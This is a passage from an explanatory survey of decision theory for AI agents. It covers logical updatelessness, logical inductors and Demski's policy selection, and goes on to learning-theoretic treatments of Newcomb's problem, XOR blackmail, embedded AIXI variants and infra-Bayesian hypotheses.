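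Both agents follow UDT but have different priors, and it is unclear which prior the theory refers to. The digit was always fixed. A standard Bayesian prior assigns certainty to every logical truth, including the digit, so an agent with that prior has nothing to be updateless about. At the other extreme, an agent whose prior contained no mathematics could not work out what either policy is worth. The prior has to include enough arithmetic to plan with but not the trillionth digit of π, even though the digit follows from the arithmetic. According to *Coherent Care*, one of the main questions facing supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should include.

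Withholding the axioms of arithmetic from the agent does not produce the right kind of ignorance, because the agent can still learn to predict what a computation will return. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, which calls what is missing "logical updatelessness", considers a reasoner that assigns probabilities to strings of bits without knowing which mathematical theory they come from. A short program can print π. Printing a string that matches π for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program, so a powerful reasoner of this kind gives that string a much lower probability. Once it has seen enough of π, it therefore predicts the later digits too, even though it is uncertain which theory it is in.

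One could also object that the problem makes no sense, since no possible world contains a different digit. Omega might simulate the agent with a false value for the digit written into its calculations, but an agent can compute the digit in many ways, some hard to recognize, and two agents that always act alike could fare differently in the simulation because they calculate differently. Another version avoids impossible worlds by supposing that nobody can compute the digit today but everybody can tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay tomorrow if the digit is odd. Tomorrow, Omega awards the $10,000 with that probability if the digit is even, and asks for the $100 if it is odd. By anyone's estimates today, agents that will pay do better.

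### Prices for mathematical claims

To play this game, an agent needs sensible probabilities for claims it has not yet proved or refuted. The standard tool is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The wiki guide *Logical induction incomplete* describes it as an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines these probabilities over time.

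The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader is a program that computes each day's trades, and it is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

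Suppose shares in "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" trade at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one of each, collect $1.20 and owe $1 however the digit turns out. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader makes 20 cents a day without risk. This profit counts even before anyone computes the digit, because the rules value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has shown so far. A trader exploits the market if, under this valuation, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

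The known algorithm runs more and more traders, each with a limited budget. Every day it looks for prices at which their combined orders can earn almost nothing. Such prices always exist because each order must vary continuously with the prices.

It follows that the price of each sentence converges, and that in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, even if finding the proofs would take much longer than the market has been running. If the parities of a series of ever more distant digits look like fair coin tosses to every efficient trader, the price of "even" approaches 50 cents. Logical counterfactual mugging requires this kind of ignorance.

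But these guarantees hold only in the limit. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days gives any trader only a finite profit. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

### Choosing a policy early

A logical inductor that has run for long enough knows the digit, so an agent that acts on its latest prices refuses to pay. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes choosing a policy with a little thought and then using much more thought to carry it out. Suppose that on day n the agent has time to run its inductor to stage n. Let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as the logarithm of n to base 2. On day 1,048,576, f(n) is then 20. The agent proceeds as follows:

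1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n).
2. It takes a finite list of policies. Each is a program that receives the prices from stage n and returns an action.
3. It uses the prices from stage f(n) to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and adopts the best.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives those prices to the policy it adopted and does what the policy prescribes.

Write Pₙ for the prices at stage n, E with the subscript f(n) for expectations at the early stage, and U for utility. Then

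π* = argmax over π of E_f(n)[ U | the agent adopts π ]

action on day n = π*(Pₙ)

At stage 20 the trillionth digit is as likely to be even as odd, so "pay if asked" has an estimated value of $4,950 and the agent adopts it. By stage 1,048,576 the agent may know that the digit is odd. It pays anyway, and it can still use the digit for any other purpose that its policy allows. So the agent can keep learning mathematics, as long as it settles how it will respond to the digit before it knows what the digit is.

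The estimates in step 3 condition on adopting a policy, as EDT conditions on an act, so the agent has to explore by adopting a random policy on rare days that the early market cannot predict. This exploration solves the five-and-ten problem. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grows too fast, most of the estimates are poor, and the market probably overrates the policy with the highest estimate. With slower growth, a trader can profit by betting against whichever policies are near the top, and these bets correct the prices. Demski expects some growth rate to work but does not calculate it.

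The number n may also be too large for the early market to trade in sentences about it. The early stage therefore evaluates policies for an unspecified day x with f(x) = f(n), and the policy uses the actual n later.

The method fails on Troll Bridge. In Demski's version for this agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on an exploration day. As long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds the Löbian argument against crossing, and from then on the agent crosses only when exploring. Making f grow more slowly only delays this. Demski offered the argument as a sketch. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested checking the case where a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth favors crossing. Demski answered that this trader would lose its influence once the prover showed that crossing was bad, at least if prices jump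 to $1 on proof, but agreed that the argument needed a more careful check.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

So far Omega has been at least as capable as the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Suppose the agent can run its inductor to stage 1,000,000, while the predictor can reach only stage 1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small box.

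The agent has enough time to repeat the predictor's whole calculation before it chooses, and thereby learns what is in the opaque box. Taking the small box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot follow the agent's million stages, but it can work out that the agent will learn the prediction and take both boxes regardless, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's extra computation therefore leaves it with $1,000, whereas an agent too slow to simulate the predictor could have one-boxed and collected $1,000,000.

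Researchers first posed the problem for agents that reason by proof. In that version, the predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove what the agent will do, and the agent has more time. With logical inductors, a single measure of power is enough, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the conclusions of stronger proof systems.

Policy selection recovers the million if the agent chooses its policy at a stage the predictor can reach. At stage 20, the agent cannot yet tell what the predictor will conclude, so its estimates still reflect that predictors reward one-boxing policies. It adopts the policy "leave the small box, whatever I find out later". The predictor can repeat those 20 stages, find the same policy and fill the box. By stage 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full and still leaves the $1,000 behind. It is then in the same position as in transparent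 Newcomb, except that it learned the contents by calculating rather than looking. If it had waited until well after stage 1,000 to choose a policy, it would already have known the prediction and taken both boxes.

The best policy depends on how the predictor turns its estimate into money. Suppose it fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent then does best to one-box just over 95% of the time, with randomness that the predictor cannot see through, and averages about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its estimated probability p of one-boxing, the agent's average is

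1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest when p is one, so the agent always leaves the small box.

The fix works only if the agent is still ignorant at some early stage. Demski tests this with an agent whose creator wants flowers planted. The creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent has an unrelated utility function, under which planting lowers utility but never having existed lowers it more. If the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it chooses to plant. But a designer could reasonably give the inductor axioms about the agent itself, or its sensory data, from the start. Then even the earliest stages would imply that the agent exists, and policy selection would give it no reason to plant.

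### How fast should f grow?

A simplified model shows what the choice of f affects. Suppose an inductor knows the dth digit of π from stage d onwards and, before that, gives odd and even a probability of one half each. On day 1,000,000, Omega asks for $100 because a particular digit of π is odd.

| f(n) | Stage that picks the policy | 10th digit | 500th digit | 500,000th digit | First day on which stage 1,000 picks the policy |
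|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ log₂ n | 4 | pay | pay | pay | 2 to the power 2^1000 |
| log₂ n | 20 | refuse | pay | pay | 2^1000, or about 10^301 |
| √n | 1,000 | refuse | refuse | pay | 1,000,000 |
| n | 1,000,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1,000 |

The slower f grows, the more of Omega's offers the agent honours, but the longer it relies on policies chosen with almost no reasoning. With the logarithm, the agent would need about 10^301 days before its policies reflected a thousand stages of reasoning. Its commitments would also expire. It would pay when an offer depends on the 500th digit only until day 2^500, when the stage that picks its policy reaches that digit. A constant f would prevent this, but the agent would then rely for ever on one early stage whose prices could be nonsense.

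Ignorance at an early stage can lead an agent to choose a worse policy, even though the policy can use everything the agent learns later. Consider a smaller mugging in which Omega takes $1 on an odd digit and pays $2 on an even one. The agent can also compute a hint, a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit is even with probability 75% if the hint is 1 and 25% if it is 0, and Omega leaves the hint unchanged when it predicts what the agent would have done on the other parity. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the hint is 1 is worth ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. The agent can adopt the better policy at an early stage without knowing the hint, since the policy can read the hint later. But it does need to know how informative the hint is and that Omega leaves it unchanged, because a different policy could be better if Omega changed the hint along with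 the digit. An inductor at stage 4 doesn't assign reliable probabilities to such things.

An agent that chooses its policy too early is also easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and truthfully explains that he would have paid the agent $10,000 if 57 were prime and he had predicted that the agent would pay in the actual case. 57 is not prime, since it equals 3 × 19, but the agent pays him if it picks its policy while it still gives "57 is prime" a probability above about 1%. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings over easier mathematical facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

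No one has found a principled way to pick f. Demski's arguments concern the agent's long-run behaviour, which is the same for many different functions on a suitably hard series of problems. The logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm both let the agent learn eventually, and the arguments give no reason to prefer either on day 1,000,000. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't help, since it permits any prices at a given early stage. Demski thinks each level of processing power gives the agent a different picture of what depends on its choice, and that none of these pictures is the correct one, though some are more sensible than others. Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", but maintained that it solved more problems at once than any other known trick.

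Commenters on the post looked for ways around the choice. Armstrong suggested identifying muggings at the very start and deciding then how to respond to each. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize a mugging. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested using a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how stage f(n) should choose the policy. Martín Soto, who had by then worked on the problem with Demski, answered that extra levels protect the agent from some harmful knowledge but also give more influence to the earliest and least informed stage. Someone still has to choose how fast f grows. Soto argued that no general solution is possible because one would have to know in advance exactly which facts to ignore, and finding that out requires either thinking about them or having a lucky prior.

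That argument doesn't rule out an f that works well in the circumstances an agent is likely to meet. Demski's answer to Ngo was to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious for an AI. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that is not updateless enough could miss out on cooperation with distant agents that reason as it does.

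Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* extends the trade-off from mathematics to all information, and a commenter on it proposed a cleaner rule, under which agents update on everything they compute and nothing they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It refuses to pay over a digit of π it has worked out, but the commenter doubts that such offers would be common and notes that an agent could sometimes commit itself in other ways, such as by building another agent. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between computation and observation, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, and that other agents might not accept the same restriction. The line seems clear enough for a program with a separate input channel, such as Dai's S with its input X. The larger problem is Agent Simulates Predictor. An agent that updates on its own simulation of the predictor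 takes both boxes, and weak predictors seem much more likely to occur than bets on digits of π. Anyone who examines a program more powerful than themselves is a weak predictor, as the flower-planter's creator may have been.

### Later work on logical updatelessness

Soto worked with Demski on these questions in the summer of 2023 as a fellow of PIBBSS, a research programme that brings people from other fields into AI safety. Soto's CV lists the result as *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a technical report by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel, with a paper to follow. According to *Retrospective*, by the fellowship's organizers, Nora and Dusan, the aim was to find an algorithm with certain loosely defined properties that a good decision theory should have, and to work out which of them conflict. The algorithm they found had many of these properties but lacked some important ones. Soto later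 said that the team had also tried versions with several levels of policy choice, as Ngo suggested, but that the trade-off remained. In late 2024, Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* described the joint work as still unpublished and mentioned just one "limited tiling result" for a decision theory based on logical induction.

A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property would not choose to remove it from itself or its successors, so tiling is a form of reflective consistency. In March 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published tiling theorems for UDT in *Understanding Trust*, and said they knew of no earlier ones. The simplest concerns UDT1.1. For any policy in which the agent rewrites some of its own later choices, there is another in which it makes those choices directly and only pretends to rewrite them. The two policies look the same from the outside, and the theorem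 assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so they are equally good. A UDT1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

UDT1 can suffer from the coordination failures that led Dai to replace it, so the second theorem adds the assumption that they don't occur. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, since the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are coordinated. They then look for assumptions about how the agent reasons about its own choices. They describe all their results as sketches.

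These theorems take the prior as given, so they do not answer the question about π. An agent refuses Omega if its prior includes the trillionth digit and pays if it doesn't, and under the theorems' assumptions it has no incentive to modify itself in either case. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned paper, tries to replace the ideal reasoner in the theorem for UDT1 with one that learns by logical induction. It argues that, under further assumptions, the average apparent benefit of self-modification per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Like the guarantees for logical inductors, this claim concerns the long run and does not imply that any particular early policy is sensible.

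Another approach is to define the updateless choice through logical counterfactuals. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes an axiom system that reliably gives the utility an agent would have earned with a different strategy, and uses it to construct a substitute for updatelessness. But this only replaces one unsolved problem with another, since no one has such a system.

According to a profile by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Demski now puts less emphasis on perfecting decision theory and more on modelling something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. The new model uses two logical inductors, both of which update. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents the progress of AI, and the model is used to study when the first should trust the second.

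## Repeated Newcomb and blackmail: the challenge from learning

The agents in the earlier problems already know how accurate Omega is and what it does with its predictions, but the theories don't explain how they learned this. In August 2019 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, argued that this omission undermines the whole debate, in a comment on Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy wrote that philosophers and alignment researchers assume they can take a model of the world as given and then ask how to decide. They choose a form for the model, such as a causal graph, and that form largely settles the decision theory. But a form of model is meaningful only if there is a way to learn models of that form.

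Computational learning theory studies what an algorithm can learn and how much data and computation it needs. A learning agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of models of the world that it considers. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on realizability. They think this assumption is implausible for an agent in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Without realizability, a Bayesian agent can become confident of something false.

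Learning theorists measure an agent's performance by its regret, the gap between the reward it received and what the best policy in some comparison class would have received. A good learner may do badly at first, but its average regret per round should approach zero. The time discount determines how much the early mistakes matter. If a reward k rounds away is weighted by γᵏ, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives all future rounds together about as much weight as 100 undiscounted ones. Kosoy studies what happens as γ approaches one, which gives the agent more and more time to benefit from what it learns.

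A poor hypothesis class can determine an agent's decision by itself. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against an Omega that is right 99% of the time, and in every model in the agent's class, the opaque box has the same chance of being full whatever the agent takes. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in all of these models, so the agent two-boxes. It finds the box full on 1% of days, concludes that the chance is 1%, and predicts accurately from then on. Its average regret relative to one-boxing is $979,000 a day. To do better, it needs models in which the chance depends on its choice, and it must try one-boxing.

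### Repeated Newcomb

A simple reward-learner doesn't need a model of Omega. Suppose it tries each option 100 times and records the average payoff. In a typical run, the averages match the expected payoffs that EDT calculates, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The learner then takes one box on most days, and more experience reinforces that choice.

Kosoy considers this significant because such a learner looks like a CDT agent. In its model of the world, actions and past observations affect later observations, but nothing causes the actions, which the agent sets. It one-boxes because it has learned that taking one box makes the money appear. This is physically false, since Omega filled the box earlier, but no observation available to the agent contradicts it. On this view, CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem only when someone gives the agent the physically correct causal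 graph. Finnveden instead concludes from the same behaviour that such learners end up with the policy EDT recommends in most or all situations.

Kosoy's claim that *any* reinforcement learner will come to one-box is too strong. It holds if Omega predicts the act itself. But many learners choose partly at random, and a predictor that has read such an agent's code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the agent will take. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In a Newcomblike decision process, rewards and later states can depend on the agent's policy, meaning its probabilities for each action, as well as on the action it takes. They think this is more realistic for AI, and give the example of self-driving cars. A car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days may find that caution works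 well, because other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Once everyone knows that such cars are always cautious, drivers cut in front of them.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. The probability that the box is full equals the policy's probability of one-boxing.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
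|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.50 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

In every row, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, but the overall average rises with the probability of one-boxing. A learner that compares actions under its current policy measures only the difference within a row.

Bell and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Suppose a learner estimates the value of each action, its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and it comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this game the only one is to two-box every time, which is the worst policy available. (A learner that stops exploring can escape the theorem, because it may never find out what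 two-boxing would pay.)

A learner that never settles on one action may still do well. Suppose it keeps a running average for each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and takes the other action 1% of the time. After a long spell of one-boxing, its average for one-boxing is about 9.9. Its occasional experiments with two-boxing yield about 14.9, so the average for two-boxing climbs until the learner switches. Under the new policy the opaque box is nearly always empty, so the average for two-boxing soon falls below 9.9 and the learner switches back. Overall, it two-boxes on only about 2% of days. A learner that starts by two-boxing does worse. It earns about 5.1, and its experiments with one-boxing yield only about 0.1, so it keeps two-boxing.

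In other problems, learners can fail to converge. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick a city by a fair coin toss. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot follow this policy, so it never converges. A softmax learner, which gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities, can approach such mixtures. In simulations of a similar problem, it usually did so if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even this learner almost surely never converges. In another problem, a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, their simulated learners switched between actions in ever longer cycles.

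The remedy is to learn the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Kosoy had noticed the difficulty too, writing in 2019 that a predictor can be perfect only if the agent doesn't randomize or the predictor has access to the agent's random bits. Kosoy thought an agent would find it hard, though probably not impossible, to discover a predictor that responds only to the agent's action probabilities. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies, and it one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy makes that the better policy. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so their experiment tests how the agent decides, not whether it could have learned the rules.

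### XOR blackmail

Learning from rewards leads to the policy that UDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, at least when Omega predicts acts, but the same kind of learning leads away from UDT's policy in XOR blackmail. In this problem, with the figures from *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. He explains the whole setup in the letter.

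| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when a letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying changes which days bring a letter but never prevents an infestation. An EDT agent that has received a letter still pays, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't affect whether the house has termites. A UDT agent refuses because a policy of refusing has the lower average loss.

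Suppose the reward-learner faces the blackmailer every day and keeps separate averages for the days when a letter arrives. It loses $1,000 each time it pays and $1,000,000 each time it refuses, so it learns to pay. It then loses $990 a day more than an agent that never pays. Finnveden's remark about learners and EDT applies exactly to this case.

Kosoy's answer is to change the form of the hypotheses. An incomplete model predicts some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent values a policy by the worst average result that the model allows, and it looks for the model and policy with the best guarantee. Write p for the probability of an infestation and c for its cost. Two incomplete models fit everything the agent will ever see:

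- Infestations happen with probability p, whether or not a letter comes and whether or not the agent pays.
- If the agent pays a letter, no infestation happens.

Under the first model, an agent that always refuses loses an average of pc, or $10,000, per round. The second model does not specify when letters come. In its worst case, no letter arrives, the agent has nothing to pay, and the termites come, so the model guarantees only that the loss will not exceed c, or $1,000,000. If the first model is in the agent's class and the agent can learn it, the agent's average loss approaches pc or less. An agent that always pays loses (1 − p) × $1,000 more than pc on average, so the learning agent has to refuse on all but a vanishing share of days.

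The agent never has to work out whether paying really prevents termites. The evidence never refutes the second model, but its guarantee is too weak to affect what the agent does. Making the model more specific doesn't help. If it also predicts letters on 99% of days, which is what a payer would see, its guarantee improves only to a loss of $10,990. If it predicts a letter every day, its guarantee is a loss of just $1,000, but the first day without a letter refutes it. The solution depends on judging models by their guarantees, a strong assumption about how to choose under uncertainty that Kosoy's later infra-Bayesian theory develops.

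### What an agent could not find out

In 2019 Kosoy thought that even this kind of learner could not solve counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails, but the agent doesn't face tails in that round. The agent's models relate observations to earlier actions and observations, so none of them contains this rule. Repeating the game gives only indirect evidence, because an agent that began paying and then received $10,000 prizes could not tell Omega from a patron who rewards people for having paid in the past.

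Suppose instead that the agent can bind itself before each toss. It then earns $4,950 on average on days when it promised to pay, and nothing on days when it did not. By comparing the two, it can test Omega's rule, and learning with incomplete models works again. Kosoy doubted that the problem was fair without such an option, where a fair problem is one that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve. An agent that suspected it lived among such muggers could still build a successor able to bind itself.

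This argument is strongest against an agent that meets Omega with no relevant experience. An agent that had read Omega's code, or watched Omega deal with hundreds of other programs, could have good evidence about Omega's rule before its own first mugging. It could use that evidence only if its hypothesis class can express the rule. Kosoy's position soon changed, and in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Kosoy included counterfactual mugging among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves.

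### The exchange with Demski

Demski agreed that one cannot separate learning from decision theory, but questioned the reliance on promises. An agent that can bind itself may do so before it knows much, and then be bound by a foolish promise forever. Kosoy replied that promises should expire after a finite time, whose length the agent might choose as it goes along. Demski accepted that this usually works, except when agents race to commit first.

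The agent still needs a way to set the length of its promise. It could name a deadline, or name a date on which it will name a deadline, and so on. Demski compared this to the unsolved problem of choosing how early a logical inductor should pick its policy. Demski hoped to judge such schemes by the regret they lead to, but had none to propose.

They then turned to a repeated version of Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. Kosoy distinguished two kinds of predictor. The first learns from the agent's past choices and is simple enough to fit inside the agent's hypothesis class, so the agent discovers that one-boxing several times in a row gets the box filled, and it one-boxes. The second reads the agent's source code once and ignores what the agent does, so the agent learns to two-box against it.

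Demski objected that even with a predictor that learns, the agent one-boxes only for the sake of later rounds. Suppose the predictor fills today's box if the agent took one box yesterday. Taking both boxes today gains $1,000 at once and costs $1,000,000 tomorrow, so an agent with discount factor γ prefers it when

1,000 > 1,000,000γ

or when γ is below 0.001. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, where the second box adds 5 and a full box is worth 10, any γ below one half is enough. Kosoy's reply was that such an agent *should* take both boxes, because it cares very little about tomorrow and gets what it wants. An agent that must learn from scratch needs a γ close to one anyway, or it has no time to benefit from learning.

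Demski thought impatience was not the real problem. If the agent and the predictor could both think for a while before the first round, each with the other's source code, an agent that predictably one-boxes would find the box full in that round. One-boxing would then pay even for an agent that cared about nothing later. The last round raises the same difficulty. An agent that expects no more Newcomb-like problems has no future reward to protect, so it takes both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. One-boxing in the second-to-last round then protects no future reward either, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round. Over ten rounds, the agent would collect $10,000 instead of $10,000,000.

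This doesn't happen with an Omega that predicts each act directly. The agent has learned that one-boxing brings the million in the same round, so neither the discount nor the number of remaining rounds matters. Demski granted that learning theory does well in this case. The dispute is about predictors too weak to follow the agent's whole calculation. Kosoy doubted that these make a fair test, because a much stronger agent could work out what the predictor expects and do the opposite, which makes it odd to assume that the predictor is usually right. Kosoy had once jokingly proposed a "predictor" consisting of one line of code that always defects, with a note saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will.

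Demski answered that an agent able to confound the predictor has no reason to do so. It could spend its first hours practising on small problems of the same kind, notice that agents who decide early tend to do better, and then decide early itself. Kosoy found this reasonable and offered a way to model it. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more compute than the predictor has, in which case the predictor may defect. The agent can learn an incomplete model in which the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and runs no such programs. Acting on this model guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is the best available if the agent can't exploit the predictor, so the agent learns to cooperate and to limit its own thinking.

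This narrows the disagreement considerably, because a learner can acquire through practice the restraint that policy selection builds in. But the practice has to resemble the real case, and the agent has to recognize the resemblance before it has thought too much. UDT has an advantage when neither condition holds, but it then relies on an untested prior.

### Agents that predict their own actions

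The theory of universal agents addresses the same question but starts by assuming unlimited computing power. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an idealized agent that considers every environment a program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Like someone playing a video game, it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it is trying to predict. It therefore has no model of itself or of how its choices might be correlated with anyone else's.

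*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so each action it takes is evidence about which program produces the sequence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes two ways to apply EDT to a series of choices, by conditioning on the next action alone or on the whole plan. Joint AIXI conditions on the next action.

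With this change, the agent loses realizability. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so a sequence that includes them need not match any model it considers. Wyeth and Hutter consider worst-case actions in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy. The probability it assigns to the entire run of copies shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI keeps it above a fixed positive number.

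The problem arises partly because the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, since some of the programs it uses stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling these probabilities to add up to one makes the agent eventually predict any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. They leave open whether this extends to environments with randomness. They have proved that joint AIXI can fail, but they don't know whether it would ever choose the harmful sequences.

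A reflective oracle restores realizability. It answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the same oracle, and avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to give an agent a hypothesis class that contains its own policy. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle also learns the copying rule, even if nothing can compute the bits being copied. The result also covers random environments. If an incomplete model sets computable upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit, and the true probabilities stay within them, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range. So a Bayesian predictor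 can learn the kind of partial regularity that Kosoy's approach relies on, without a full model of everything else.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) builds on this basis an agent that predicts its own future actions along with its percepts and plans one step at a time. This agent can learn things about itself that AIXI cannot. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site might find that radiation in certain rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, planning to behave properly each time, while Wyeth's agent would come to expect the misbehaviour and stay out.

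But an agent that has to predict itself may also fail to trust itself. Suppose it is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. Its best plan is to jump in and swim. If it thinks it might jump in and then choose to sink, it may stay on the shore and never learn that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will act sensibly in the future. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and suspects that the theorem is false as stated.

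Even if the theorem were repaired, Wyeth's agent would still not be a UDT agent. It conditions on its whole history before it acts, so when the termite letter arrives it has the same reason to pay as any other EDT agent.

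## Worlds that depend on the agent's policy: the infra-Bayesian account

Kosoy answered XOR blackmail with incomplete models, which predict some features of the world and leave the rest open. In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed this idea into a general theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* offers it as a replacement for Bayesian learning when realizability fails, and also as a way to implement UDT.

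### A set of distributions and its worst member

A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent does not say how likely each member of the set is. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, require the set to be nonempty, closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). If Ψ is the set and f is a payoff, the expected value of f is the lowest value that any member gives it:

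E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent then takes the action for which this worst-case value is highest. This is the maximin rule.

Suppose the walker with the umbrella has lost her barometer and knows only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 40%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 7 whatever happens. Leaving it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value lies between 6 and 9. Judging each option by its worst case, she compares 6 with 7 and carries the umbrella. A Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the same range would put the chance of rain at 25%, value leaving the umbrella at 7.5, and leave it at home.

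A set of distributions commits the agent to less than a single distribution does, so it is more likely to be true. The real chance of rain changes from day to day through processes far too complex for the walker to model, so if all her hypotheses were fixed probabilities of rain, they would all be false. The interval is true as long as each morning's chance stays inside it, whatever process produces that chance. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a string of bits in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn and use this regularity without modeling the remaining bits. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to its own movements but only sets of probabilities to what the people around it do, who may also react to its past actions.

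To define what it means to learn such a model, write f^M(a) for the lowest expected reward that model M allows when the agent takes action a. The regret over T rounds is

REG(M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of ( T · max_a f^M(a) − expected total reward )

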